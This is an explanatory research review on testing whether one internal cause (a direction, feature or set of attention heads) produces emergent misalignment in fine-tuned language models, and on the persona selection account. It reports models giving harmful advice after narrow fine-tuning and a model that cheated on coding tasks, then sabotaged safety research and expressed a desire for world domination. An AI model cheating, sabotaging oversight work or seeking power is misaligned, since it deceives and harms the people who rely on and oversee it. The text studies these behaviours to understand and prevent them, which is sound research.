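Causal abstraction goes further by testing a hypothesis about what each component computes. The Stanford AI Lab explains it with a small network that adds three numbers and has three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, S1, stores the third number separately, and then adds it to S1.

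According to this hypothesis, the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, S1, and then adds the third. The input [1, 3, 5] gives S1 = 4 and a total of 9, while [4, 5, 6] gives S1 = 9 and a total of 15. To test whether L3 stores S1, researchers save L3's activation while the network processes [4, 5, 6] and insert it while the network processes [1, 3, 5]. If the output is 9 + 5 = 14, that is evidence that L3 plays the role of S1.

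One exchange is not enough, though, as we can see by working out what other hypotheses about L3 predict. In each case the network still processes [1, 3, 5], but L3's activation comes from a different input:

| What L3 stores | Output with L3 from [4, 5, 6] | Output with L3 from [2, 7, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 14 | 14 |
| First number only | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 12 |
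| Total | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 | 9 |

If the output is 12 in the first exchange, L3 could be storing either the first number or the sum of the last two, and only the other exchange shows which. All five networks add perfectly without intervention, so their sums alone don't distinguish them.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges in which a network gives the predicted output. The Stanford AI Lab cites experiments by Geiger and colleagues showing that a network can score perfectly on its ordinary task but not on this measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

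The main practical difficulty is deciding which parts of the network to test. The hypothesis could match single units, groups of units or parts of their activations, and a large model has an enormous number of such combinations. Researchers often use probes to find promising candidates, but with so many possible matches, a successful one may not be unique.

Another severe test is to rebuild the mechanism. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Olah and colleagues studied neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. These neurons might have been detecting particular curved objects instead, so the researchers showed them artificial curves, and the neurons responded regardless of fill or colour. The researchers traced the circuit through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, then set the weights of a new network by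 hand to follow the same steps. The new network responded very similarly to the original, which would be unlikely if they had misunderstood the circuit.

### From one behaviour to several

Even a perfect explanation of how a model flatters people doesn't show that the same mechanism produces dangerous medical advice. To claim that one component is a shared cause of both, researchers should check seven things:

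1. The component is active when the model shows either behaviour.
2. Removing it makes both behaviours rarer.
3. Inserting it produces both behaviours where they would otherwise be absent.
4. It can be exchanged between cases. For example, its activations from a flattering answer, inserted during a medical question, make dangerous advice more likely.
5. Random components of matching size have much less effect.
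6. The model keeps its unrelated abilities.
7. The correlation between the behaviours shrinks when researchers hold the component fixed.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others, because several other kinds of component can resemble a shared cause:

| What the component is | Active in both | Removal weakens both | Insertion produces both | Exchange works | Correlation shrinks |
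|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By-product of the real cause | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Part that every answer needs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| One of two backups | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two separate parts treated as one | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Later step that affects only flattery | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

A probe could predict both behaviours from a by-product, but changing the by-product would affect neither. Removing a part that every answer needs is also misleading, because it disrupts both behaviours along with everything else, but inserting that part changes nothing because it is already there. If two components are backups for each other, either can produce both behaviours, so both behaviours continue when only one component is removed.

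The hardest mistake to notice is treating a group of neurons as a shared cause when it contains one set for flattery and another for dangerous advice. Removing the whole group weakens both behaviours, and activating all of it produces both. Only the exchange, which copies the group's activations from one conversation into another, reveals the mistake. When the model flatters someone about their essay, only the flattery set is active, so copying the group's activations into a medical conversation doesn't produce dangerous advice. Researchers can easily make this mistake when they choose a large component, such as an entire layer.

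The later step in the last row is an example of Weslake's case, in which a component screens off the two behaviours from each other but affects only flattery.

Researchers need to compare the effect of removing a component with the effect of removing random ones, because damaging a model in almost any way may make a behaviour rarer. Both removals should change the activations by the same amount. In a layer with 2,000 activations, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/2,000 of a vector's squared length, so simply removing it changes almost nothing. Checking unrelated abilities rules out parts that every answer needs, such as the final matrix.

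Researchers can test whether the direction explains the correlation by setting it to its ordinary strength in every copy. In the invented population of 1,000 fine-tuned copies described earlier, 73 showed both behaviours, and each behaviour occurred in 10% of the copies without the strengthened direction. If that direction is the only source of the correlation, the intervention should leave about 100 copies with each behaviour and 10 with both, as independence predicts. If 40 copies still showed both, something else would have to connect the behaviours. Researchers shouldn't set the direction to a value that eliminates both behaviours, because that would leave no correlation to measure, whatever its cause.

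These tests can also give partial results. If removing a component reduces flattery from 40% of answers to 30%, and dangerous advice from 20% to 15%, the component may be a shared cause. But most of both behaviours must come from something else, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the component "controls" them.

### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations may fit every experiment that researchers have done so far. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they call explanatory virtues. An explanation should fit the existing data, make precise predictions, avoid contradicting itself, be plausible given what we already know, and appeal to general laws where possible. They consider three other virtues the most important for choosing between valid explanations:

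- **Simplicity.** This can mean positing few things, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
- **Fruitfulness.** The explanation successfully predicts observations that nobody had when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary.** No small change to the explanation would improve its fit by more than it adds in complexity.

Their example of an explanation that is easy to vary is the Greek myth in which winter comes because Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. We could replace Demeter with another goddess, and the myth would still predict a winter every year. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace in the scientific explanation, which also predicts, contrary to the myth, that Australia has winter during the northern summer.

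Another virtue, co-explanation, bears directly on shared causes. It measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than separately:

$$\text{co-explanation} = \log\frac{p(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{p(x_1 \mid E)\cdots p(x_n \mid E)}$$

Here E is the explanation and each x is an observation. Like Reichenbach's definition of correlation, the formula compares a joint probability with a product of separate ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research does poorly on this virtue, because researchers usually explain one task at a time.

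Suppose ten copies of a model are tested for four unwanted behaviours, and five copies show all four while the other five show none. Explanation A proposes one part, strong in half of all copies, that produces each behaviour with probability 0.9 when strong and 0.1 when weak. Explanation B proposes a separate part for each behaviour, and each part works in the same way but varies independently of the others. Both explanations give each behaviour a probability of 0.5. But under A, the probability that a copy shows all four behaviours is 0.5 × (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴), or about 0.328, and the probability that it shows none is the same. Under B, each of these probabilities is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The results across all ten copies are therefore about 16 million times more probable under A.

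A defender of B can answer this by adding that training strengthened the four parts in the same copies. B then gives exactly the same probabilities as A, so the two tie on accuracy and co-explanation. A is simpler if we count parts, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that such counts treat simple and complicated things alike, and A's single part could be more complicated than B's four together. They also cite an analysis of conspiracy theories, which connect everything through hidden common causes but need many special assumptions to do so. An explanation can therefore unify several facts without being a good one.

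An intervention can distinguish A from B. In the five affected copies, A predicts that removing its proposed part will reduce all four behaviours from about 90% to 10%, while B predicts that removing any one part will reduce only one behaviour. Suppose researchers remove A's proposed part and three behaviours fall to 10%, but the fourth stays at 90%. A defender of A could say that the fourth has a backup, but that would make A easier to vary unless the defender identifies the backup and shows that removing both parts reduces the fourth behaviour too. Without such evidence, it is more reasonable to conclude that one part causes three of the behaviours and something else causes the fourth.

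## Emergent misalignment: a test of whether one internal cause produces many behaviours

Emergent misalignment is a good case for these tests, because a short round of training changes many behaviours at once and researchers can compare the model before and after. Since 2025, several research teams have proposed a direction, a set of directions or a few attention heads as its cause. Some of these candidates have passed demanding tests, but none has yet passed all seven.

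### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. According to Nadaf, an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes garbled answers. The 20% rate on eight selected questions, mentioned earlier, uses this standard.

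In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for cleaner examples using three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, risky investments and extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, models with as few as 14 billion parameters could then give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions another of Turner's results, which bears directly on shared causes. Ordinary fine-tuning can change millions of weights, but Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a "rank-1 adapter", a very small addition to the model. In the smallest version, it alters a single weight matrix W. If x is the input to that matrix, the altered version computes

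$$W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b$$

where training chooses the vectors a and b. Everything that this fine-tuning changes reaches the rest of the model as a larger or smaller amount of one vector, b. Without b, the original model returns and all the new behaviours disappear.

The harmful answers of such a model therefore do have a shared internal cause. But the experimenters guaranteed this by restricting training to one vector, b, and any two behaviours trained through b would share it, however unrelated they were. Separate parts of the later layers might also respond to b, each producing a different behaviour. The experiment still shows that one direction is enough to produce a broad pattern, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning, which could change each behaviour separately, also relies on one.

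In the original result, models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training data had asked for the code for teaching purposes. This part of the result has been hard to reproduce in a smaller model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both kinds of data, the models trained on ordinary insecure code gave between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the teaching version gave between 4.5% and 8.0%. The first training step pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers with the ordinary version, but this difference didn't appear in the trained models' answers.

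### Similar directions in separately trained models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction shared by different fine-tuned models. For each model, they averaged the activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. They then compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that most of these similarities were above 0.8. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-14B, would typically have a similarity of about 0.01, positive or negative. Soligo and colleagues could also use a direction from one model to suppress misaligned answers in another, so the similarity affected behaviour.

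Random directions are too weak a baseline, though. The models all started from the same weights, and harmful answers differ from harmless ones as text. Researchers could get a direction even from a model with no harmful fine-tuning by having it read both kinds of answer. High similarity may therefore partly reflect the shared starting weights and the differences in text.

Li and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depends heavily on the training data. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the average similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Format seems to be part of the reason. When they rewrote the medical advice as code for a Qwen model without changing its content, the similarity between the old and new directions was only 0.46.

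They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Before any removal, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. This counts against the claim that one direction causes emergent misalignment whatever the training data. It doesn't prove that insecure code causes misalignment through a separate mechanism, because the insecure-code direction may partly represent the difference between code and prose.

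It also makes the agreement between Turner's three data sets less impressive. The sets cover three subjects, but in all of them somebody asks for advice and gets a bad answer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated subject from task and found that misalignment carried over fairly evenly from one subject to another, but fell sharply when the task changed. For example, when tutoring in other subjects, a model trained to be a bad tutor misbehaved more than a model trained to write bad critiques.

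The training data also helps to predict which prompts will draw harmful answers. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the training prompts in the model's activations before any harmful training. After that training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. This doesn't rule out a shared direction, since fine-tuning might strengthen the same direction more on some prompts than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this reading. They found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that fine-tuning caused on training prompts and those it caused on test prompts.

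### A feature that turns misalignment up and down

Wang and colleagues studied misalignment without assuming that it had a single direction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o.

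They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice and insecure code, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature, because it is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its change in activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their sample.

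This is much better evidence than a correlation. The other features on the list provide a useful comparison, because they had also become more active during harmful training, but most of them had less effect on behaviour. The finding isn't limited to GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give up to 62% misaligned answers, and could bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers.

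However, both experiments found more than one such feature. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. Models trained on different data also had different combinations of active features and misbehaved in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the one produced by any single feature. The toxic persona feature thus looks like a shared cause of several behaviours, with other features needed to explain the rest.

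How active the feature is also matters. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, but the misalignment score was still zero. The feature's activity may have to pass some threshold before it changes answers, or the feature may work only in combination with other changes.

Nadaf gave the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, introducing the speaker once as dangerously reckless and once as careful, and derived a group of directions from the differences in the model's activations. Fine-tuning led to 27.7% misaligned answers, but to none when Nadaf removed these directions throughout, so that the model could not use them while it learned. Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

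The result is striking, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. We should expect this if one cause produces both the narrow and the broad behaviour, or if removing the directions prevents the model from learning much from this kind of data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it was run on only one model.

### Three shared attention heads

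Several models may share a direction even if different parts of each model produce it. To look for those parts, Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in October 2026, one each on Turner's medical, financial and sports data. On the same 168 prompts, the medical model gave harmful answers at a rate of 26.8%, the financial model at 34.5% and the sports model at 27.3%.

They prepared another 69 prompts, each with one acceptable and one harmful answer. They used 50 of these to find directions and heads, ten to check their choices and nine for the final tests. Each fine-tuned model read both answers to each of the 50 prompts. In every layer, Haseeb and Tahir averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and calculated

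$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\bar h_i^{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_i^{\text{acceptable}}\right)$$

This gave one direction per layer for each model. Next they chose a layer at which to measure the influence of individual heads. At the end of a prompt, before the model has written anything, a fine-tuned model's activations already point slightly more along v than the original model's. This shift was largest at layer 23 for the medical and financial models and close to its largest there for the sports model, so they used layer 23 for all three.

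Each of the 23 layers before it (numbering starts at zero) contains 16 heads, for 368 candidates in total. For each candidate, they ran the original model but replaced that head's output with the fine-tuned model's, and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 along v. They ranked the heads by average movement and kept the top five for each model. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models.

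The five heads account for only part of the shift. On the ten checking prompts, inserting all five into the original model produced about 22% of the full shift for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. (These percentages come from dividing the average movement by the average full shift.)

### How surprising is the overlap?

Suppose that each model's five heads were a random draw from the 368. A given head would be in one list with probability 5/368 and in all three with probability (5/368)³. The expected number of heads common to all three lists would be

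$$368\times\left(\frac{5}{368}\right)^3 = \frac{125}{368^2}\approx 0.0009$$

The observed number is three, more than 3,000 times what a random draw would give. But this comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because a random draw was never a realistic alternative. The three models are small modifications of one base model, so a head that strongly influences layer 23 in one probably does so in the others. Haseeb and Tahir also calculated the three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which alone could make the directions, and therefore the heads that contribute to them, similar.

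The choice of a single layer also reduces the number of candidate heads. All the selected heads are in layers 17 to 22, just before layer 23. Counting only the 96 heads in those layers raises the expected overlap to about 0.014, which is still tiny. Differences in influence between heads could raise it far more. Suppose that only seven heads influence layer 23 enough to reach any top five. Three random draws of five from those seven would have an expected overlap of 7 × (5/7)³, or about 2.6 heads. Nobody knows whether seven is the right number, but the calculation shows that an overlap of three could reflect the base model more than misalignment.

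A fairer comparison would repeat the whole search for fine-tunes that have nothing to do with harm, such as one that makes a model write formally. If the same three heads came top, they would be general-purpose heads that many kinds of training can use. There is some reason to expect this. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two methods to identify the most important heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models. With one method, disabling the parts chosen for a task reduced performance on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the parts chosen for other tasks. With the other, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the few attention heads that all the tasks shared had general-purpose roles.

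### Replacing and exchanging the heads

Besides examining the overlap, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's five heads while it wrote its answers, using the outputs that the original model would have produced from the same text. They sampled 16 answers to each of the nine test prompts, or 144 per condition, and repeated the experiment with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

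| Heads restored to their original outputs | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five top-ranked | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Each figure is the share of answers that a judge model rated both coherent and clearly harmful. Restoring the top-ranked heads removed about three-quarters of the harmful answers in the financial and sports models, while restoring random heads had no such effect. The number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models, so the drop in harmful answers wasn't caused by answers becoming incoherent. Restoring heads also partly addresses the worry about general-purpose heads, because it preserves whatever a head did before the harmful training, whereas disabling the head would remove that too.

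The medical result is weaker. Replacing random heads produced about a third of the reduction that replacing the selected heads did, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The random heads came from the same layers, but the experimenters didn't match them for how much their replacement changed the activations. Replacing heads that fine-tuning had altered strongly may have a larger effect simply because it changes the activations more, regardless of what those heads do.

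There were only nine prompts, so one or two unusual questions could shift all the figures considerably. Every model also still gave some harmful answers (33 of 144 for the medical model). The search covered only attention heads, but fine-tuning had also changed the feed-forward blocks, so some of the remaining cause may lie there.

Finally, Haseeb and Tahir exchanged the three shared heads between models. They didn't let the models write anything this time. Instead they measured how probable each model found the harmful answer to a prompt compared with the acceptable one, which gives a preference score S. They then calculated how much of a head group's effect another model's outputs could recover:

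$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

The subscripts show whether the three heads carry the outputs of the other fine-tuned model, the original model or the model itself. For example, the financial model had an average score of 0.013 with its own outputs and −0.107 with the original ones. With the medical model's outputs it scored −0.037, so it recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 difference, or about 58%. Averaging the ratio over individual prompts gives 0.59, the lowest of the six exchanges. The highest was 1.19, where sports outputs in the medical model had a slightly larger effect than the model's own. Results for single prompts varied much more, from 0.02 to 2.73.

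So the heads are partly interchangeable across the three models. But Haseeb and Tahir copied activations between models reading the same text, whereas the exchange described in the previous section copies them between conversations about different behaviours. Suppose one of the three heads promotes dangerous advice, another contempt for people and the third crime. If this division were the same in every model, Haseeb and Tahir's exchange would succeed even though no head would be a shared cause of these behaviours.

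Another uncertainty is that the medical model wrote all the harmful and acceptable answers. Answers written by the financial and sports models might have revealed other heads. Nobody seems to have repeated the study yet, and its authors recommend doing so with new prompts and separate training runs. All three of their runs used the same optimiser seed, so we don't know how much the top heads depend on chance in training.

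### Behaviours that change separately

If one internal quantity caused the whole pattern, models with more of it should show more of every behaviour, and models with equal amounts should behave alike. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* allows a rough check. It fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets each and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, abusive content and flattery. Some behaviours were already common, so it expresses each increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, counts as 0.4.

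Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. Random variation in the test questions would produce a difference of about 0.07. The rate on Betley's questions left 40.5% of the variation in the eight behaviours unexplained. Some of this may come from differences between the base models, each of which could have its own single cause. But results also differed between data sets when averaged over the same eight models. Neither insecure code nor incorrect mathematics produced any misaligned answers to Betley's questions, yet the code increased discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics increased deception by 0.31.

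The behaviours separate most clearly in Google's Gemma-4-31B. On average, fine-tuning increased its deception by 0.425, but increased flattery by only 0.011 and discrimination by 0.014. The deception figure looks large because deception was already common before fine-tuning. From a starting rate of 60%, it would mean a rise to 77%. Even so, a cause that raised all eight behaviours together wouldn't leave two of them almost unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B's overall rate of misbehaviour barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%, possibly because the fine-tuning method left large parts of its unusual architecture untouched.

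Still, the single rate accounted for about 60% of the variation, so the behaviours have a lot in common. A few causes that each affect several behaviours would fit these results better than either one cause or eight separate ones.

The training examples that contribute most to misalignment also differ between models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found this in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, all of which became misaligned on the same bad career advice. It estimated how much each example contributed and checked the estimates by retraining. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, removing the most influential 20% of examples reduced the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The differences in influence don't prove that the models differ internally. Turner and colleagues reported a sudden change in the fine-tuned weights during training,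 but *An Emergent Mirage* found that such changes did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

### Which tests have the candidates passed?

The table applies the seven tests from the previous section to the three best-tested candidates. A dash marks a test without a clear result.

| Test | Toxic persona feature in GPT-4o | Nadaf's directions in Qwen2.5-14B | Selected heads in Qwen2.5-3B |
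|---|---|---|---|
| Active in several behaviours | Yes | Yes | Only as an average over prompts |
| Removal makes them rarer | Yes | Yes, when removed during training | Yes, in part |
| Insertion produces them | Some of them | Yes | – |
| Exchange between behaviours | – | – | Only between models |
| Other parts have less effect | Yes | Yes | Yes, though narrowly for medical |
| Unrelated abilities remain | Answers stay coherent | Coherent, but with some loss of ability | Coherent, and little change on 30 maths questions |
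| Correlation shrinks when held fixed | – | – | – |

The features and directions have passed both the insertion and removal tests, so we can call them causes of misaligned answers. The heads have passed a removal test, but inserting them into the original model has so far only shifted its activations, and we don't know whether it would make the model write harmful answers. For all three candidates, most results are overall rates of misalignment. Such a rate can fall by half because every harmful behaviour became half as common, or because some disappeared and others stayed the same. Only the first would be good evidence that all the behaviours share a cause.

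It is therefore reasonable to believe that harmful advice on different subjects works partly through the same internal directions in models of the same family, and perhaps through some of the same heads. The evidence doesn't support a single cause for everything researchers call emergent misalignment, and the results on insecure code and deception count against there being one.

The correlation test would be the most useful next step. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one model on different data, reset a candidate direction in every copy, and see which harmful behaviours still rise and fall together across the copies. If dangerous advice and abusive content no longer rose together but deception still varied with one of them, the direction would explain the first link, and researchers could then look for the cause of the second.

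## Can a persona or trait be the cause?

People who sabotage their customers' software are probably more likely than others to lie and wish people harm. A language model learns from text about people, so it may pick up these connections too. Training it to write insecure code could then make it write like someone who also does other harmful things. On this view, emergent misalignment has a psychological cause, the character the model portrays, and the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is part of how the model represents that character.

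### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a general account of chatbots, and credit earlier writers with much of it. They hold that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many real people and fictional characters, which they call personas, because predicting what a character will say requires some model of that character's beliefs and aims. In post-training, developers train the model further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", which refines the Assistant persona. To predict how a chatbot will behave, they recommend asking what the Assistant would do.

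On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. In an invented case, a model starts with three possible Assistants: one conscientious (probability 97%), one careless (2%) and one malicious (1%). They would add a certain security flaw without being asked with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 60%. If the user asks for the flaw, each would add it with a probability of 90%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how strongly that character predicts the example, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Rounded, it gives:

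| Assistant | Before training | After one unrequested flaw | After two unrequested flaws | After two requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 97% | 45% | 2% | 97% |
| Careless | 2% | 28% | 33% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 28% | 65% | 1% |

The unrequested flaws make it much more probable that the Assistant is malicious, and therefore more probable that it will do the other things malicious characters tend to do. The requested flaws don't change these probabilities, because all three characters would have added them.

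Real training can't work exactly like this. After thousands of unrequested flaws, the calculation would make a malicious Assistant practically certain, but only a minority of the original insecure-code models' answers were misaligned. Perhaps training favours a character who is rarely openly harmful, or perhaps it only loosely resembles weighing evidence. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way.

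The account is a common cause claim stated in psychological terms. *R²A* (2026) expresses it as a formula, which for a finite number of personas becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where x is the context, z the persona and y the answer. Unlike the model's fixed weights, z may differ from one conversation to the next, so a persona could explain why harmful answers cluster in some of them.

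But the formula alone rules nothing out, because with enough personas it fits any behaviour, just as a hidden factor with enough values fits any set of correlations. *R²A* also points out that the formula's two terms needn't correspond to separate modules in the network. The persona selection model is more specific because it includes the claim that personas come from the pre-training text. Behaviours should therefore go together in a model if they go together in the people and characters that the text describes.

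### Changing what the training examples imply

Researchers can test the account by changing what an answer implies about the Assistant while keeping the answer the same. Inoculation prompting does this by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Anthropic's short summary of the account, *The persona selection model*, describes a version of Claude that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the model no longer expressed that desire. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

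Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique in four settings. In one, they changed the prompts to request code that works only on the provided test cases. Across the four, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and almost as much of the desired skill.

A simpler explanation for this doesn't involve character. If a prompt already makes a model cheat, the training answers are close to what the model would have written anyway, so training changes the model little. As this explanation predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly elicited a behaviour before fine-tuning also inoculated best against it. The persona account can explain this result too, since a clear request to cheat leaves less to infer about the Assistant.

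Other results are harder to explain by character. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. Without special instructions, the trained models were very rarely misaligned, but the prompt "You are evil" easily made them so. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did this to some extent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also found that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 were misaligned under some benign instructions. A conscientious programmer wouldn't turn malicious when told to write secure code. It seems more likely that the models had learned to misbehave in the context of their training examples, and that a mention of coding resembles that context. And in the Qwen model that Nadaf trained, training on requested insecure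 code did not produce less misalignment than training on ordinary insecure code.

A different test trains a model on descriptions of a behaviour, with no examples of it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. So a description of a character can change behaviour, which would be surprising if fine-tuning only strengthened practised responses. But the model only needed to link a name to a language, which doesn't require a character with other traits.

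A model trained to use archaic bird names is better evidence of a whole character, because it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century. The two behaviours have little in common as tasks, but one nineteenth-century writer could easily produce both.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

If a persona is a cause inside the model, something in the activations should correspond to it. Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this using persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and a tendency to make things up. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers have a model answer questions after telling it to be evil, for example, and then after telling it to be harmless. A judge model discards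 answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The researchers average the activations over each remaining set of answers, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chen and colleagues showed that such vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces, and that adding or subtracting a vector strengthens or weakens the trait. However, the method puts everything that differs between evil and harmless answers into one vector. Marks and colleagues note that the evil vector can be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, among others. Adding the whole vector could therefore produce several bad behaviours even if each feature produced only one of them, and in that case it would be a mistake to treat the vector as a single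 cause.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether these vectors come from pre-training. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour from 17 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, taken at different points in its pre-training. The first usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pre-training, though humour developed much more slowly than evil. Vectors from early versions could still steer the finished chatbot, which supports the claim that post-training draws on traits the model has already learned. But much of the traits' representation changed during pre-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end, so about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the later direction.

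*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support for the persona selection model because probes detected emotion equally well in pre-trained models and in their instruction-tuned versions. This evidence is weaker than evidence from steering because it comes only from probes.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Lu and colleagues studied whole characters instead of single traits. They had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, averaged the activations for each role into one vector, and calculated the principal components of these vectors. Capturing 70% of the variance took four components in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The largest component, which they call the Assistant Axis, has roles such as teacher and librarian at one end and ghost and demon at the other. It arranged the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

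Marks and colleagues add that the same axis exists in the pre-trained versions of these models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. Pushing a chatbot's activations away from the Assistant end appears to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. This is good evidence that the Assistant is built partly from characters learned in pre-training. It is less clear that the axis causes the Assistant's various habits, because the largest component depends on which roles the researchers chose to compare.

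Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that a persona affects other parts of the model. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much the default Assistant prefers a task. It is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strongly active for phishing when the model adopts an evil persona. Different personas may therefore share most of the same mechanisms and change the values within them.

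### Does a trait explain behaviour or only summarise it?

Saying that a model gives dangerous advice because its persona is malicious explains nothing if the dangerous advice is the only evidence of malice. A would-be doctor in a Molière play makes the same mistake when he says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to make people sleep. Some definitions of a persona invite this objection. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour with a brief description, such as "unsafe". Under that definition, a persona can't cause the pattern because it is the pattern.

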